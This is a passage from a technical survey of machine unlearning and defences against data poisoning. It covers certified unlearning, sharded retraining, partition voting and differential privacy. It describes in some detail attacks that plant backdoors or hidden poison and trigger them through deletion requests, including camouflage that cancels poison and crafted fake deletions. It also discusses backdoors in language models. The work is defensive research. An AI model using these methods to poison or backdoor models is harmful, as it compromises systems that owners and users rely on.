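The F1 scores in the table come from *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026). F1 combines precision and recall, and equals accuracy in a test like this one. Most Newton-based methods assume that the forget set resembles the rest of the data, but real requests often cluster, for instance when many people in one country ask for deletion at once. The retained data then has a different mix from the original data, so the best weights lie further from the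 original weights and a single Newton step misses them by more. The bound on this error also becomes looser, so the method adds too much noise.

They take several Newton steps and limit the length of each one. The method predicts how much a step should reduce the loss, then measures the actual reduction. If the two agree well enough, it accepts the step. Otherwise, it tries a shorter one. On CIFAR-10 with a biased forget set, the model scored 73.6, 3.2 points below the retrained model. The damped Newton step left a gap of 9.3 points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gaps were 1.4 and 4.2 points, respectively. The retrained models in the two CIFAR-10 tests differed by 1.6 points, so part of the improvement may come from the difference in baselines.

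A forget set whose images all share a trigger and a label is about as biased as a forget set can be. Guo and Cao, Koloskova and colleagues, and Mu and Klabjan all deleted clean data, so none of their experiments measures how well a certified method removes a backdoor.

### What the certificate means for poison

If the owner has found all 500 poisoned images, a certificate limits how much more likely the backdoor is to appear after unlearning than after retraining. Suppose that one retrained model in a thousand responds to the trigger. With ε = 1, at most 2.7 unlearned models in a thousand can do so, plus the tiny allowance δ. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, because the inequality holds for every set of models, including the set that classifies a frog with the trigger as an aeroplane. Testing a finite list of suspected triggers can't establish this limit for every possible trigger.

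However, the certificate covers only the examples on the list. If the owner has found only 350 of the 500 images, it guarantees only that the model is close to a retrained one that still has the backdoor. If retraining leaves the backdoor in place 99% of the time, then by the same inequality a method with ε = 1 can produce a clean model at most 2.7% of the time. A certified method will therefore almost certainly fail here, whereas Potion can succeed because it does not imitate retraining.

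### Whether indistinguishability is the right goal

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that researchers should stop trying to make unlearned models indistinguishable from retrained ones and instead seek guarantees about a model's outputs, for instance that it reveals a person's private information at most 1% of the time. Their definition calls for acceptable outputs on at least a share 1 − α of the data to keep, and unacceptable outputs on at least a share β of the data to forget. An unacceptable output is one the owner has chosen to suppress, such as the correct label of a forgotten image.

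They argue that models with similar weights can behave very differently. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five pretrained image classifiers, which changed the weights by at most 2% overall but lowered accuracy by 12 to 82 percentage points. They also show that a model unlearned with Koloskova and colleagues' method relied on different parts of a forgotten image than a retrained model did.

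This objection is sound against methods that only bring the weights close together, but it does not apply to a valid certificate. The (ε, δ) inequalities compare the probabilities of sets of models, and one can define a set by what its models output. When ε is 1, if 1% of the comparison models misclassify a given image, no more than about 2.7% of the unlearned models can. A single pair of models is weak evidence for or against unlearning, since two models retrained with different random seeds can also rely on different parts of an image.

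Alkhatib and colleagues also point to a theorem showing that a model's owner can forge evidence of unlearning. The owner can present a training history that appears never to have used the deleted data, even though training on that data would have produced the same sequence of weights. Forgery is a serious problem for members of the public who have to trust a company, but it matters much less to an owner who wants to repair a poisoned model and has no reason to deceive anyone.

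Their strongest argument is that a retrained model may still do what the owner wants to prevent. An image generator trained on openly licensed pictures drew a recognisable SpongeBob when they prompted it to, although the character was absent from its training data. They also retrained an ImageNet classifier without the forget set. Its accuracy on the deleted images fell from 84% to 33%, but when it gave a set of likely labels instead of one, the set contained the correct label almost as often as before. Likewise, if the poison is not discovered, the retrained model still has the backdoor.

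Guarantees about a model's outputs depend on knowing which inputs to check. To certify that a backdoor works less than 1% of the time, the model's owner needs a representative sample of triggered inputs, which they cannot collect without knowing the trigger. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that their guarantees can fail if an adversary chooses inputs unlike those in the sample. They suggest statistical methods that tolerate some change, but these still require some idea of how the inputs will differ.

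A model can also give good outputs while its weights still hold the knowledge it was meant to forget. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to recover forgotten knowledge by making small changes to the weights. Under this test, models unlearned by gradient ascent or an influence-function update behaved quite differently from retrained ones. The survey also reports a proof that such recovery is limited for certified models. Alkhatib and colleagues themselves want research on protecting the weights to continue alongside output control.

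The owner of a poisoned model can reasonably use a certificate for the examples they have identified and output tests for any trigger they know or can reconstruct. Neither method covers an unknown backdoor that comes from poison the owner hasn't found.

### Using up the error budget

The Newton method retrains whenever its bound on the accumulated error passes the threshold. Marchant and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this safeguard. The attacker submits slightly altered training examples and later asks for their deletion one at a time. Each deletion adds a large amount to the bound, so the owner has to retrain much more often. The attack leaves the model's accuracy almost unchanged.

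To create the examples, the attacker takes ordinary images, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the pixels by gradient ascent to increase the error limit ‖X‖‖Δ‖‖XΔ‖, while keeping the total change to each image small. Maximising only the length of the step Δ worked nearly as well and took about 29 seconds instead of 39. Ignoring the poison's own effect on the trained model cut the time further, to about 9 seconds, and hardly weakened the attack.

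Marchant and colleagues measured how many deletions a logistic regression model could process before it had to retrain.

| Dataset | Ordinary deletions | Attacker's deletions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 only | 132 | 8.2 | 94% |
| MNIST, all digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 42.2 | 9.0 | 79% |

At the rates in the first row, 500 deletions would trigger about 55 retrainings instead of 4. If retraining takes a thousand times as much computation as a quick update, the average deletion would take about 13 times as much as before. With less noise and a weaker penalty on large weights, every malicious deletion triggered retraining. The attacker does not need the owner's data either, since examples crafted on similar data from another source were just as effective.

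The owner can make the model less sensitive by using more noise and a stronger penalty. In the most protected setting on the two-digit task, the model processed 512 malicious deletions between retrainings, but its accuracy was about 92%, compared with nearly 97% in the best setting. Filtering the training data is difficult because the changes are small, and a filter that rejects influential examples would also reject unusual but honest ones. Processing deletion requests in batches would limit the number of retrainings, to the extent that the law lets the owner wait.

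Another option is a method whose running time does not depend on the data. Noisy fine-tuning and rewinding can both fix their number of steps in advance, so this attack cannot slow them down. Marchant and colleagues warn that crafted examples might then do other damage, such as leaving the deletion incomplete. A valid proof covering every possible forget set would rule out incomplete deletion, but a method that relies on estimated constants might be vulnerable. Marchant and colleagues tested the attack only on linear models.

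### Requests that depend on the published model

Most certificates assume that people choose what to delete without looking at the model. Koloskova and colleagues' definition, for example, covers a series of requests only if no request depends on earlier results. In practice, people may ask for deletion because of what a published model does, and an attacker can study each new version before sending the next request.

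Deletion requests that depend on the published model can break the guarantee. Suppose training includes a secret coin toss, the published model reveals the result, and a user asks for deletion only if the coin came up heads. The unlearning method removes the user's data perfectly but keeps the old result, while retraining would toss the coin again. After a deletion, the unlearned model therefore always shows heads, while a retrained model shows heads half the time, so an observer can tell them apart. If the forget set had been chosen in advance, the unlearned and retrained models would have had the same distribution.

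The random vector b in the Newton method can have the same role as the coin. It stays the same across deletions, and the published weights reveal something about it. If people use that information to choose what to delete, the remaining data also depends on b, and the proof no longer applies as it stands.

Under an adaptive guarantee, the certificate holds even when each deletion request depends on all the models published so far. A model's owner can provide this by adding enough noise to every published model that it reveals very little about the random choices made in training, or by making fresh random choices after each deletion, which takes more computation. In 2021, Varun Gupta and colleagues studied adaptive requests and demonstrated an attack on SISA, which trains separate models on parts of the data. An owner who accepts deletion requests from strangers needs an adaptive guarantee,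 since an attacker can look at the model before deciding what to delete.

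## Training so that later repair is cheap or unnecessary, and what it costs

All the repairs described so far, except example-tied dropout, start from a model trained in the ordinary way. An owner who expects deletions or poisoned data can change the training so that retraining takes less work or a few bad examples have less effect.

### SISA: retraining one shard at a time

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

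1. Divide the training data at random into S shards and train a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between them.
2. Divide each shard into R slices. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then train on the first two slices and save again, and so on.
3. To classify an input, let the models vote or average their predicted probabilities.
4. To delete an example, go back to the checkpoint saved before its slice came in, take the example out, and repeat the training from there. The other models stay as they are.

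The removal is exact, because the other models never used the example and the affected one goes back to a point before it did.

With 20 shards, each CIFAR-10 model trains on 2,500 images, so one deletion means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. If the owner collects K randomly placed deletions and handles them together, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

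For 60 deletions this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, so on average only one of the 20 models needs no retraining. With 500 scattered poisoned images, the chance that even one shard contains none of them is about one in seven billion, so the owner almost certainly has to retrain everything. Handling the 500 images one at a time would take far more computation, because 500 retrainings, each a twentieth of a full training run, add up to about 25 full runs.

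Slicing saves less retraining than sharding. With 50 slices, deleting an image from the last slice means repeating only about 4% of the shard's training, but deleting one from the first means repeating all of it. The average saving is about a third because the later steps use more data and take longer.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with the training data split into 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions. Top-five accuracy, which measures how often the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19 percentage points because each shard contained too few pictures of each of the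 1,000 classes.

Starting every model from the same pretrained network reduces this loss of accuracy. With 10 shards on CIFAR-100, this approach left accuracy only about four points below that of a single model. But every shard's model inherits whatever the pretrained network learned, so SISA cannot remove poison from the pretraining data without a lot of compute.

The checkpoints also take up space. Twenty shards of 50 slices need 1,000 of them, which for a ResNet-18 comes to about 44 gigabytes.

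Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the examples that people are most likely to delete, so that most deletion requests fall on a few small shards. An owner worried about poison could group data by source, and would then need to retrain only a few models if one source turned out to be bad. *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization (2026)* measured retraining speed and accuracy when the bad data sits in one shard. The model locates faults in power transformers, and broken sensors had corrupted some of its training data. Retraining was 2.01 times as fast with two shards and 3.97 times as fast with four, and removing the bad data from the two-shard model raised accuracy from 95.7% to 99.1%.

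SISA does not help find poison. If the owner of the CIFAR-10 model has identified 350 of the 500 altered images, each shard still contains seven or eight of the other 150. The backdoor survives if so few images are enough to implant it in a model trained on about 2,500. Bourtoule and colleagues did not test this, because they designed SISA for privacy and set poisoning aside.

### Outvoting the poison

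*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against poisoning by majority vote. It trains one model on each of k partitions of the training data and proves how many poisoned examples the vote can withstand, even if nobody identifies them.

The proof holds only if each example's partition depends on that example alone. If the owner assigned images to partitions in order, inserting one image could move all the later ones. Levine and Feizi therefore sum each image's pixel values and use the remainder after division by k to choose its partition. They also fix the order of the images and the random seed, so the same partition always produces the same model.

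Adding or removing one example now changes one partition, and so at most one vote. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the leading class and n₂ the number for the runner-up. In the worst case, r changes move r votes from the leader to the runner-up, leaving n₁ − r and n₂ + r. The leader stays ahead if

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, which means r < (n₁ − n₂)/2

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, 34 for "frog" and 12 for "truck", with the other four votes scattered. Ten poisoned examples can at worst change the count to 24 to 22, so "frog" still wins. Eleven can produce a tie at 23, which "frog" wins only if the tie-breaking rule favours it. Twelve can make "truck" win. The proof assumes that a single poisoned example can make a model vote for anything, so it covers every kind of poison.

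This count is for examples the attacker adds. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one partition and the new one may enter another. Ten changes therefore cover ten added images or five altered ones.

The owner can calculate the margin on data that may already be poisoned. If the vote is 34 to 12 for "frog" and the owner's dataset differs from the clean one by at most ten changes, training on the clean dataset would also have produced "frog". This guarantees that the poison did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

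It also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks (2023)* points out. The owner calculates the margin for the triggered frog as for any other picture. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy (2026)* removes this condition for small triggers by also adding random noise to the input, and certifies robustness to combined changes to the training data and the input. Its experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10.

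The table shows the trade-offs of the vote. The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and provably safe. The training times are for one graphics processor, calculated from Levine and Feizi's time per partition.

| Dataset | Partitions | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 changes | 6.6 hours |
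| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 changes | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 changes | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 changes | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, false labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 labels | 0.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, false labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 labels | 5.5 hours |

The last two rows assume that the attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can therefore use features learned from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be partitioned between models. The times in these rows exclude the time spent learning the features.

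The method cannot certify anything against the 500 altered images in the running case. They count as 1,000 changes, and the largest possible margin with k partitions is k/2, so the owner would need at least 2,000 partitions of 25 images each. The vote may still defeat the backdoor, but there is no proof that it will.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation (2022)* obtains stronger guarantees by using each example in several of the models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning (2022)* proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If this is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already close to the best possible defence, and much further improvement would probably require learners that need less data.

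### Exact certificates against false labels

Changing a model's vote usually takes more than one bad example, so the assumption that one is enough is too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with a calculation for attacks that change only labels. Its method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many false labels it would take to make each model vote for each class, then finds the fewest that would change the ensemble's overall vote.

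Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 for "cat" over "dog", with ties going to "cat". The standard certificate covers up to two false labels, because three could each flip one model and make the vote 4 to 6. If flipping any of the "cat" models takes 20 false labels, the attacker needs 60 and the certificate rises from 2 to 59.

A companion method, ScaLabelCert, calculates the number for each model. It uses the fact that an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, which compares a test image with every training image. If the owner penalises large weights strongly enough, one such kernel method weights every training image equally, whatever its label. With two classes, the score is then the sum of the training images' similarities to the test image, each added or subtracted according to its label.

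If the contributions are 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, the score is 10. A false label reverses the sign of a contribution, so the attacker should start with the largest. Reversing the 5 lowers the score to 0, and reversing the 3 lowers it to −6, which changes the answer. The attacker therefore needs two false labels, so the certificate is exactly one. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples, but this one needs little more than sorting a list.

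On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified robustness to a median of 219 false labels with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. In several tests, one model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that heavy partitioning can waste the robustness a model already has.

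In these comparisons, which hold the type of model fixed, using few partitions worked better only when the penalty on large weights was strong, and more partitions helped when it was weak. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 ordinary linear classifiers was certified against a median of 392 false labels on CIFAR-10, well above the newer method's 219, although the two papers define the median slightly differently. The newer method's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs 10 models instead of 1,000. Its certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and do not cover altered images.

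### Partitioning a graph

Many datasets have too few labels to divide among partitions. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. In one citation graph, 281 partitions would leave about four labelled papers in each partition, too few to cover the graph's seven classes. Even with 80 partitions, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model.

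Dividing the links causes a similar problem. Beyond about 50 partitions, hardly any papers in a partition are still linked, and the ensemble does worse than a network that ignores the links. Such a network is already immune to false links, so the ensemble's certificate has no value.

Their solution fills each partition with artificial data made only from that partition's contents. It spreads the few known labels along the links, trains a model, and adds the model's most confident predictions as further labels. It also adds links between papers that the model confidently puts in the same class. Because no information passes between partitions, each false label still affects only one vote. Accuracy typically returned to between 70% and 80%.

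The method assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. The label defence worked on a graph with 169,000 nodes, but defending against false links as well takes too much memory and time on large graphs. On the smaller graphs, certificates against false labels and false links together hardly covered a single change.

### Voting on every word

A language model's answer is a long series of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time, so that they all continue from the same text.

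A certificate against a particular harmful output can hold against more poisoned examples than a certificate against any change. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, with 14 votes for "Sorry", five for "I" and one for "Sure". Five poisoned examples could move five votes from "Sorry" to "I", which would then win by 10 to 9, but that change may be harmless. The attacker would have to move at least seven votes to make "Sure" win, by 8 to 7.

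The largest ensemble had 500 copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 100 of 50,000 examples of an agent choosing which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples to cause a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning.

Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when the 500 models ran one after another. Running them in parallel brings the time back to 0.3 seconds but needs much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models share most of their computation, made answers about six times as fast but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

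Longer answers are harder to protect. Ordinary voting among 20 models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on people's preferences between answers, guaranteed about the first six tokens against one poisoned example and less than one token against nine. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised the guarantee against one poisoned example to about eight tokens, but hardly changed the guarantee against nine.

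The vote worked much better against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data to make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. At the higher of two randomness settings, the attack succeeded between 3% and 49% of the time against single models and at most 6% against ensembles. The certificates do not guarantee this result, because 10% of the data is far more than 20 votes can provably withstand. However, the attacker did not adapt the attack to the vote.

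### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy protects a single model. It uses the same ε and δ as certified unlearning, but compares training on two datasets that differ in one example. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise at each step. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning (2020)* explains that poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions, so clipping can help by limiting their length and noise by obscuring their direction.

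The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. With δ = 0, one changed example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. An attacker who changes k examples can apply that limit k times:

P(backdoor with k poisoned examples) ≤ e^(kε) P(backdoor without them)

This is called group privacy. Suppose that one clean training run in a thousand produces a model that responds to the trigger, and that ε is 0.1. Ten poisoned examples can raise that probability to at most 0.27%, and 50 can raise it to at most 14.8%. At 70 examples, the limit passes 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. With ε = 1, this happens at seven examples. A positive δ raises the limit further. With δ = 0.00001, the limit for 50 examples at ε = 0.1 rises by about 1.4 percentage points.

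*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) shows that differential privacy sets a minimum number of training examples an attacker must change. Suppose a non-negative score measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. To reduce the average score by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε examples, where ε is the privacy parameter. For ε = 0.1 and τ = 10, the minimum is 24 examples. The paper's attacks needed more than the minimum, so the protection may be better than the bound guarantees, or stronger attacks may exist.

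Enough noise to stop a real attack can make the model much less accurate. *Witches' Brew (2020)* reports that keeping its attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy by more than 20 points. The evidence on backdoors is mixed. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a 2020 study by Sanghyun Hong and colleagues as showing that DP-SGD works against poisoning. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice? (2023)* describes the same study's results on backdoors as not promising, and calls the theoretical bound loose. The 2026 work on certifying backdoors improves the bound by using the whole curve of ε and δ values that a training method satisfies, instead of a single pair.

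Differential privacy does not replace deletion because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, each example keeps some influence unless ε is zero, and with ε = 0 the model cannot learn anything.

### Practising on simulated poison

Adversarial training normally trains a model on altered inputs so that it can handle them later. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues adapted it to defend against data poisoning. In each batch of training images, they choose some as targets and alter others so that learning from them would push the model towards wrong answers on the targets. They then train the model on the altered images and the targets together, all with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist the manipulation. I-BAU uses a similar adversarial method after training, but searches for triggers instead of poison.

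Melis Ilayda Bal and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to false labels. Their simulated attacker changes the labels that most influence the current classifier, which then trains on the altered labels.

The owner doesn't need to know which examples are bad, but has to guess what kind of attack to simulate, and there is no certificate for other kinds. Mohgaonkar and colleagues warn that defences of this type often rely on rules of thumb and have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

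Creating the poison also slows training down. If it takes five extra gradient calculations per batch, training takes about six times as much computation.

### Costs, and the problem of scale

| Method | Training | Storage | Each prediction | Clean accuracy | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, 20 shards | About the same as one model | 1,000 checkpoints with 50 slices per shard | 20 models | Less than 2 points lost on simple tasks; 19 points on ImageNet's five-guess measure | ResNet-50 |
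| Partition voting | Each example used once per pass, plus a fixed cost per model | One model per partition | One run per partition | 70% on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, 45% with 1,000 | Language models with 4 billion parameters, alignment training only |
| Differential privacy | One model, but each example's gradient needs clipping | One model | One model | Over 20 points lost on CIFAR-10 to hold back Witches' Brew | Language model with 1 billion parameters, fully trained |
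| Adversarial training | Several times as much as one model | One model | One model | Usually some loss, depending on the simulated attack | Mainly image classifiers |

Differential privacy is the only one of the four methods that has covered the whole training of a language model. *VaultGemma (2025)* presents a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way on the same data mixture as Google's Gemma 2 models. At its release it was the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy, though its purpose was privacy. No developer appears to have publicly reported using any of the four methods to protect one of today's leading language models against poisoning.

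The guarantees fall far short of protecting large language models against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found can plant a simple backdoor. To certify a unanimous vote against 250 added documents, an owner must split the training data into about 500 partitions. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used for the study's largest model would leave 520 million per partition, less than a tenth of what its smallest model trained on. Generating each token of an answer would then require running all 500 models. With differential privacy at ε = 0.1, the group-privacy factor for 250 documents is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. Even if the owner finds all 250 documents, SISA with 20 shards saves no retraining, because randomly scattered documents will almost certainly reach every shard.

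## Attacks made through deletion requests, and the defences against them

A model owner who accepts deletion requests from the public lets strangers change the model after training. Marchant and colleagues exploited this to force extra retraining. A deletion request can also activate hidden poison, ruin the model's accuracy, erase knowledge that nobody asked to erase, or reveal private data. Some of these attacks use false requests, which the owner can refuse, but others use genuine requests that the law may require the owner to carry out.

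### Poison that waits for a deletion

Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Poison*, add two groups of images to the training data. One is ordinary clean-label poison, made with the Witches' Brew method and meant to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. The other is camouflage, which cancels the poison's effect, so a model trained on both groups classifies the picture correctly. The attacker later asks the model's owner to delete the camouflage, and the poison takes effect.

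The attacker can therefore choose when the attack takes effect, whereas ordinary poison takes effect as soon as the owner deploys the model. Di and colleagues imagine a social network that uses a model to block unsuitable images. An attacker could prepare the model to let through a damaging picture of a politician, then trigger the attack by sending the deletion request shortly before an election.

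Exact retraining cannot prevent this attack. Let C be the clean data, P the poison, K the camouflage and A the training procedure. The first model is A(C ∪ P ∪ K). Deleting K exactly gives A(C ∪ P), which is the model an ordinary poisoning attack would have produced. A certified unlearning method would end up close to the same poisoned model.

The cancellation is easiest to see in a model with two classes, labelled 1 and −1, that gives each image x a score f(x) and has the loss −yf(x). For every poisoned image with label y, the attacker adds a copy with the label −y. The pair contributes

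−yf(x) + yf(x) = 0

to the total loss, whatever the model's weights are. Training proceeds as if neither image existed, and deleting the copy leaves the poison at full strength.

An owner can defeat this version by removing every image that appears with both labels. For neural networks, Di and colleagues keep the labels correct and alter the pixels. They take images from the target's true class and change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They choose the changes so that training on these images pushes the weights in the direction that would teach the model to classify the target correctly.

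In the main CIFAR-10 tests, poison and camouflage each made up 0.6% of the data, or about 300 images. The camouflage hid working poison at least 70% of the time in four of the six networks, and about 30% of the time in the other two. Overall accuracy hardly changed at any stage. Each figure comes from only a few runs, but the attacker doesn't need a high success rate, because an attacker who can rehearse privately on a similar model can discard the failures. If one attempt in five works, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success.

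*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) applies the same idea to backdoors. In the running example, the attacker would add the images with white corner pixels and the label "aeroplane", plus a second group with the same white pixels and correct labels. The second group teaches the model to ignore the pixels. UBA-Inf also alters this group very slightly so that a small number of images is enough. It uses influence functions on a substitute model to find the changes that most increase the loss on the backdoor examples.

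The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a simple patch trigger. PUMA is an approximate method based on influence functions, and GBU is one that replaces the deleted examples with altered ones.

| Unlearning method | Attack success before deletion | Attack success after deletion | Clean accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 21.9% | 100% | 93.5% |
| SISA, three shards | 12.3% | 100% | 90.7% |
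| PUMA | 21.9% | 80.4% | 89.5% |
| GBU | 21.9% | 83.6% | 90.5% |

The attack worked best with exact unlearning methods, probably because approximate ones left some of the camouflage's influence behind. Better unlearning does not protect against this attack. *BadFU* (2025) extends the attack to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

In both attacks, the deletion request contains images that the attacker has altered, so an owner might notice something odd about them. UNCLEAN, an attack by Arazzi and colleagues, spreads a weak malicious signal over several classes. Its deletion request, however, contains only carefully selected, unaltered examples, so inspecting the request cannot reveal the attack.

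The UNCLEAN paper tests its attack with five approximate unlearning methods but not with exact retraining, so it is unclear whether the attack depends on the errors of approximate methods, in which case retraining would stop it, or on the removal of the clean examples. Of the three defences tested, I-BAU helped the most.

### Checking the data, the request and the repaired model

The owner's first chance to catch a camouflaged attack is to screen the training data before anyone asks for a deletion. Huang, Mao and Zhong tried three filters, Spectre, ABL and D-BR. Two caught only about 10% of the camouflaged backdoor images, and the third caught at most about 30%. Enough images survived for the attack to succeed more than 85% of the time after the deletion. Di and colleagues found that their poison and camouflage had similar internal features, which makes it hard for filters that look for unusual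 features to remove them. But they acknowledge that a later defence against the Witches' Brew method might also stop their attack.

Tracing an error back to the training data that caused it doesn't help at this stage either. Delta-Influence, for example, requires an input that the model gets wrong, and camouflage is meant to prevent such errors until the deletion.

Partition voting can in principle limit the harm without finding the poison, because its guarantee also applies to the ensemble that remains after a deletion. But Levine and Feizi's certificates for CIFAR-10 cover far fewer than 300 altered images.

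The owner can also screen the deletion request. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) had already described a backdoor attack of this kind in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*. Huang, Mao and Zhong tested two ways of recognising the images such an attacker wants deleted.

One defence measures how uncertain the model is about each image, assuming that camouflage lies in a region where the backdoor and the true label compete. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to reject 10% of honest requests, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time after full retraining. On the other three datasets, it succeeded 81% to 90% of the time.

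The other check works only with SISA and measures how much the separate models disagree about an image. Its results varied widely. With three shards, it reduced the attack's success rate to 1.7% on a set of traffic signs but only to 92% on CIFAR-10. With five shards, the rate on the traffic signs was 55%. An owner cannot tell in advance how well the check will work.

The remaining defence is to test the model, but testing it before the deletion achieves little because the backdoor is still nearly inactive. None of three scanners, including Neural Cleanse, flagged a model with UBA-Inf's camouflage on any of the four datasets. Repairs made before the deletion don't last. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 5–15%, but deleting the camouflage with PUMA or GBU raised it again to 71–88%. If the owner retrains from scratch,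 the repair is lost altogether.

The same tests work much better after the deletion. Neural Cleanse then detected the simple patch trigger, and all three repairs reduced the trigger's success rate to about 12% or less. Huang, Mao and Zhong object that repeating these checks after every deletion would take too long, but that depends on how the owner unlearns. I-BAU and adversarial neuron pruning each took no more than a few minutes on CIFAR-10, so either would add little to the time full retraining takes. They could take longer than a fast approximate update, but an owner can process deletions in batches and test once per batch.

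More seriously, the tests detect only some attacks. When Huang, Mao and Zhong replaced the patch with Narcissus, a clean-label trigger, no scanner flagged the model after the deletion. Repair reduced the attack's success rate only to 84–90% after full retraining and to 51–55% after the approximate methods.

Backdoor scanners do not work against the attack in *Hidden Poison*, which has no trigger and changes the model's answer to one picture. The model's owner could run the old and new models on the same inputs and examine any on which they disagree, since deleting 300 images should change few answers. But this means keeping the old model, which is still influenced by data the owner has agreed to delete.

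### Requests to delete data that was never there

Unlearning methods work on the assumption that the forget set came from the training data. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines an attack that is possible when nobody checks this. The attacker submits pictures that look like training images but contain small changes designed to make the unlearning step damage the rest of the model.

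Let U(θ, X) be the weights after the owner unlearns the images X from a model with weights θ. The attacker wants to maximise

g(X) = L_retain(U(θ, X))

which is the loss on the retain set after unlearning. If U is gradient ascent, the attacker can simulate the whole update, calculate how each pixel affects the final loss, and change the pixels in the direction that raises it. This requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can estimate the direction by adding a random pattern Δ to the images, subtracting the same pattern, and comparing g(X + Δ) with g(X − Δ). That still requires a way to measure the loss after a simulated deletion, which is more than an ordinary user of a model can normally do.

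A linear classifier shows how small changes can add up. Suppose training simply adds together all the examples, each multiplied by its label:

w = Σ yᵢxᵢ

To delete an example, the owner subtracts yᵢxᵢ from the weights. This is exact unlearning if the requester submits the real xᵢ. If an attacker submits xᵢ + eᵢ instead, the subtraction leaves an error of −yᵢeᵢ in the weights.

Let w_r be the correct weights after the deletion, and let u be the vector of length 1 that points in the same direction. The attacker sets every eᵢ to yᵢεu, where ε is the size of the change. After m deletions, the model's weights are

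w_r − mεu

If mε is greater than the length of w_r, the weights point the opposite way and every prediction is reversed. With 10,000 examples of length 1 in a space with very many dimensions, the examples are almost perpendicular to one another, so the weights left after 1,000 deletions have a length of about √9,000, or 95. Changing each of the 1,000 submitted examples by a tenth of its length gives mε = 100, which is greater than 95.

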